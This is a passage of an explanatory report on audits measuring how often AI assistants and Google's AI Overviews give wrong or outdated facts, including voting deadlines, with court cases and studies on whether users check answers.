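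An audit on a single day can also be unrepresentative. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many of the answers were reliable, but some models presented old figures or policies as current, or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. In a few cases, a model gave materially different answers to the same question.

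### Google's AI Overviews

Many people read AI-written answers without choosing to use an assistant, because Google puts AI Overviews above its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to check these Overviews. Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. It used GPT-5 to compare each Overview with the answer key, and its own model to check whether the cited passages supported each statement.

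| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the right answer | 85% | 91% |
| Right answers without full support from the cited pages | 37% | 56% |

So the answers became more accurate but harder to check. In February, only 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

One of the errors was about when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. None of the three pages it cited settled the date. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years.

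Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked sources on a larger scale. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. In total, 11% were unsupported, compared with Oumi's figure of about a third.

Oumi compared each claim with the specific passages that the Overview cited, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Neither figure is an error rate, because a claim can be true even if the cited page does not mention it.

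Oumi's 91% figure also has limits. Oumi kept only Overviews whose cited passages it could find, and it checked its AI judges by hand on small samples. It also sells tools for building such judges. SimpleQA contains only facts that do not change, so the test could not have caught an outdated closing time or the Overview's false claim that 2027 was not next year.

The Decoder points out that the test does not show whether users would have done better with ordinary search results. NPR and NewsGuard did compare chatbots with search engines, using questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots were better than search engines at not repeating the stories, but that AI summaries above search results did worse.

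### From an error rate to a number of wrong answers

Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year. The New York Times combined this with Oumi's result to estimate that Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation is

wrong answers = searches × share that show an Overview × share of Overviews that are wrong

With 5 trillion searches and a 9% error rate, the result depends on the middle term:

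| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 62 billion | 7 million |

"Tens of millions" an hour fits the first two rows. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion a year, which matches the second row. The third row uses the only measured share, from Xu and colleagues, and its figure is about a seventh of the first row's.

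Even the figure of 7 million an hour depends on doubtful assumptions. It applies the 13.7%, which comes from trending searches made from a server in Virginia, to all 5 trillion searches worldwide. The 9% error rate comes from obscure questions with short answers. Xu and colleagues found that 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest. By those figures, only about one trending search in 13 was a question, and nearly two-thirds of the Overviews were for other searches, such as names or products. Nobody has measured how often those Overviews are wrong. If the true error rate were 2% instead of 9%, the hourly figure would fall to about 1.6 million.

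The result also counts answers that Google displays. It doesn't show how many people believe them or how many of the errors concern dates or times.

### Voting dates and deadlines

Voting rules are a good subject for an audit because election officials publish the right answers. The rules also change from one election to the next, so an assistant that relies on old pages can easily get them wrong.

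States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports how ChatGPT and Google AI answered routine voter questions, such as how to register and when to vote. In late 2025, ChatGPT's error rate was 8.2% and Google AI's was 6.9%. In early 2026, the testers found no factual errors from either, but many answers were incomplete or did not direct voters to the official state website.

Other audits that year found far more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

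The largest audit, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, concerned the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* describes a sample of 151,872 answers about 63 races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. McQue reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers on how and when to vote were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

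| Audit | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center, early 2026 | Verifiable factual errors | 0% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated answers about voting | 13.9% |
| The same | Answers with errors that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Much of the spread in error rates comes from what the auditors asked and counted. The rate rises if incomplete answers count as failures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Headline figures may also describe the worst product instead of the average. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites error rates "as high as 48 percent" from a review of 3,000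 AI-generated voter guides.

In the midterm audit, error rates depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Late dates are more harmful than early ones because a voter who trusts them may miss the real deadline.

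### What providers count, and how they respond

Providers can measure how often their assistants make mistakes on the questions people really ask, which outside auditors can't do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives such figures. The company used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, and had a language model with web access look for errors.

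| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, without long reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, with long reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |

OpenAI has replaced all of these models, but the two columns show why the definition of an error rate matters. Longer answers have more chances to include an error. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each has a 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. A provider that reports errors per claim and an auditor who reports errors per answer can therefore give very different figures for the same product. Google's 28% for Gemini 3 differs from both kinds of figure because it describes a model without search.

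Companies usually object to audits by saying that the test does not match real use. Google's spokesperson told The New York Times that Oumi's study "has serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on Google's corrected version of the test. Errors in the answer key could therefore explain a few points of the 9%, but probably not all of it. Google's objection about what people search for is harder to dismiss.

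In another trial, Full Fact (2026) asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. For instance, three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one of a march in May 2026. OpenAI and Google raised similar objections to this trial, saying that Full Fact had used the API, which is meant for developers, instead of the consumer products. This is a fair objection, because API models may lack the search tools and instructions that the apps provide.

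Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that its assistant "consistently debunked" them. But Full Fact had already published its fact checks by then, and assistants in its trial often corrected themselves once they could find those articles. The retest therefore doesn't show what Gemini would have answered on the day a false claim appeared.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disputed parts of the findings that NPR reported before the midterms.

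### Whether people check

A wrong answer does less harm if the user checks it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical information in AI Overviews, cites evidence that users rarely compare an Overview with its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and left users no more satisfied. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

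People who don't click a link may already know roughly what the answer should be, so not clicking doesn't prove that they trust the AI blindly. Still, in BBC research that the EBU quotes, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

Some users notice errors by luck. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the answer in the AI Overview was that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi grew suspicious because a headline about the death appeared just below it.

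In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from people relying less on wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which may have been due to chance.

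Those hedges were attached to particular answers, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the same benefit from the notice under every AI Overview. Few of the audits record whether a wrong answer was hedged, so their error rates cover all errors, hedged or not, and the rate of confident errors must be somewhat lower.

### Two court cases and a missed ropeway

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake concerned a deadline. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

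Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. It saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release, so it may not have run on a modern language model, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology.

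Which?, a British consumer group, found that Meta's assistant gave the wrong timings and amounts for flight-delay compensation, and that Copilot wrongly claimed passengers always get a full refund when a flight is delayed or canceled.

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the company's own policy, whereas Google's AI Overviews summarize other people's pages. A German court still held Google liable for false answers in them, according to *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, June 2026).

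Most people misled about a time, like the couple who missed the last ropeway on Mount Misen, never go to court. Such errors become public only if someone reports them, so reported cases cannot show how common the errors are.

### Which causes an audit can identify

The three assistants that named Francis as pope in May 2025 may have made the error for different reasons. Gemini cited no source, so the name probably came from its weights. Copilot cited Wikipedia's article on Francis and called him the current pope, even though it had the right information in its context and gave the date of his death in the same reply. ChatGPT cited two pages, one of them Wikipedia's article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, so it may have relied on an old page or on its weights.

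The Stanford researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had failed to find a relevant page. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same topic that gave different facts. When the chatbots found the right page, they nearly always took the right answer from it. This breakdown applies to same-day news, which no model can have learned in training. For older facts, outdated knowledge from training would probably cause a larger share of the errors.

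The audits also barely test several causes of error. Most of their questions need no clock or time zone, and few need a calculation with dates. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser for every search, so saved history could not influence the results. None of these error rates covers a question like "Is the pharmacy near me open now?", which depends on the time and the user's location.

Even for questions that the audits cover, a wrong date can have several explanations. The late deadlines Claude gave for Michigan could have come from an old web page, the rules for a different election or a guess. The midterm auditors collected more than 1.5 million citations, so they could look for the wrong date on the pages Claude cited. If it appears there, the source was wrong or out of date. Otherwise, only Anthropic's records could show what else was in Claude's context.
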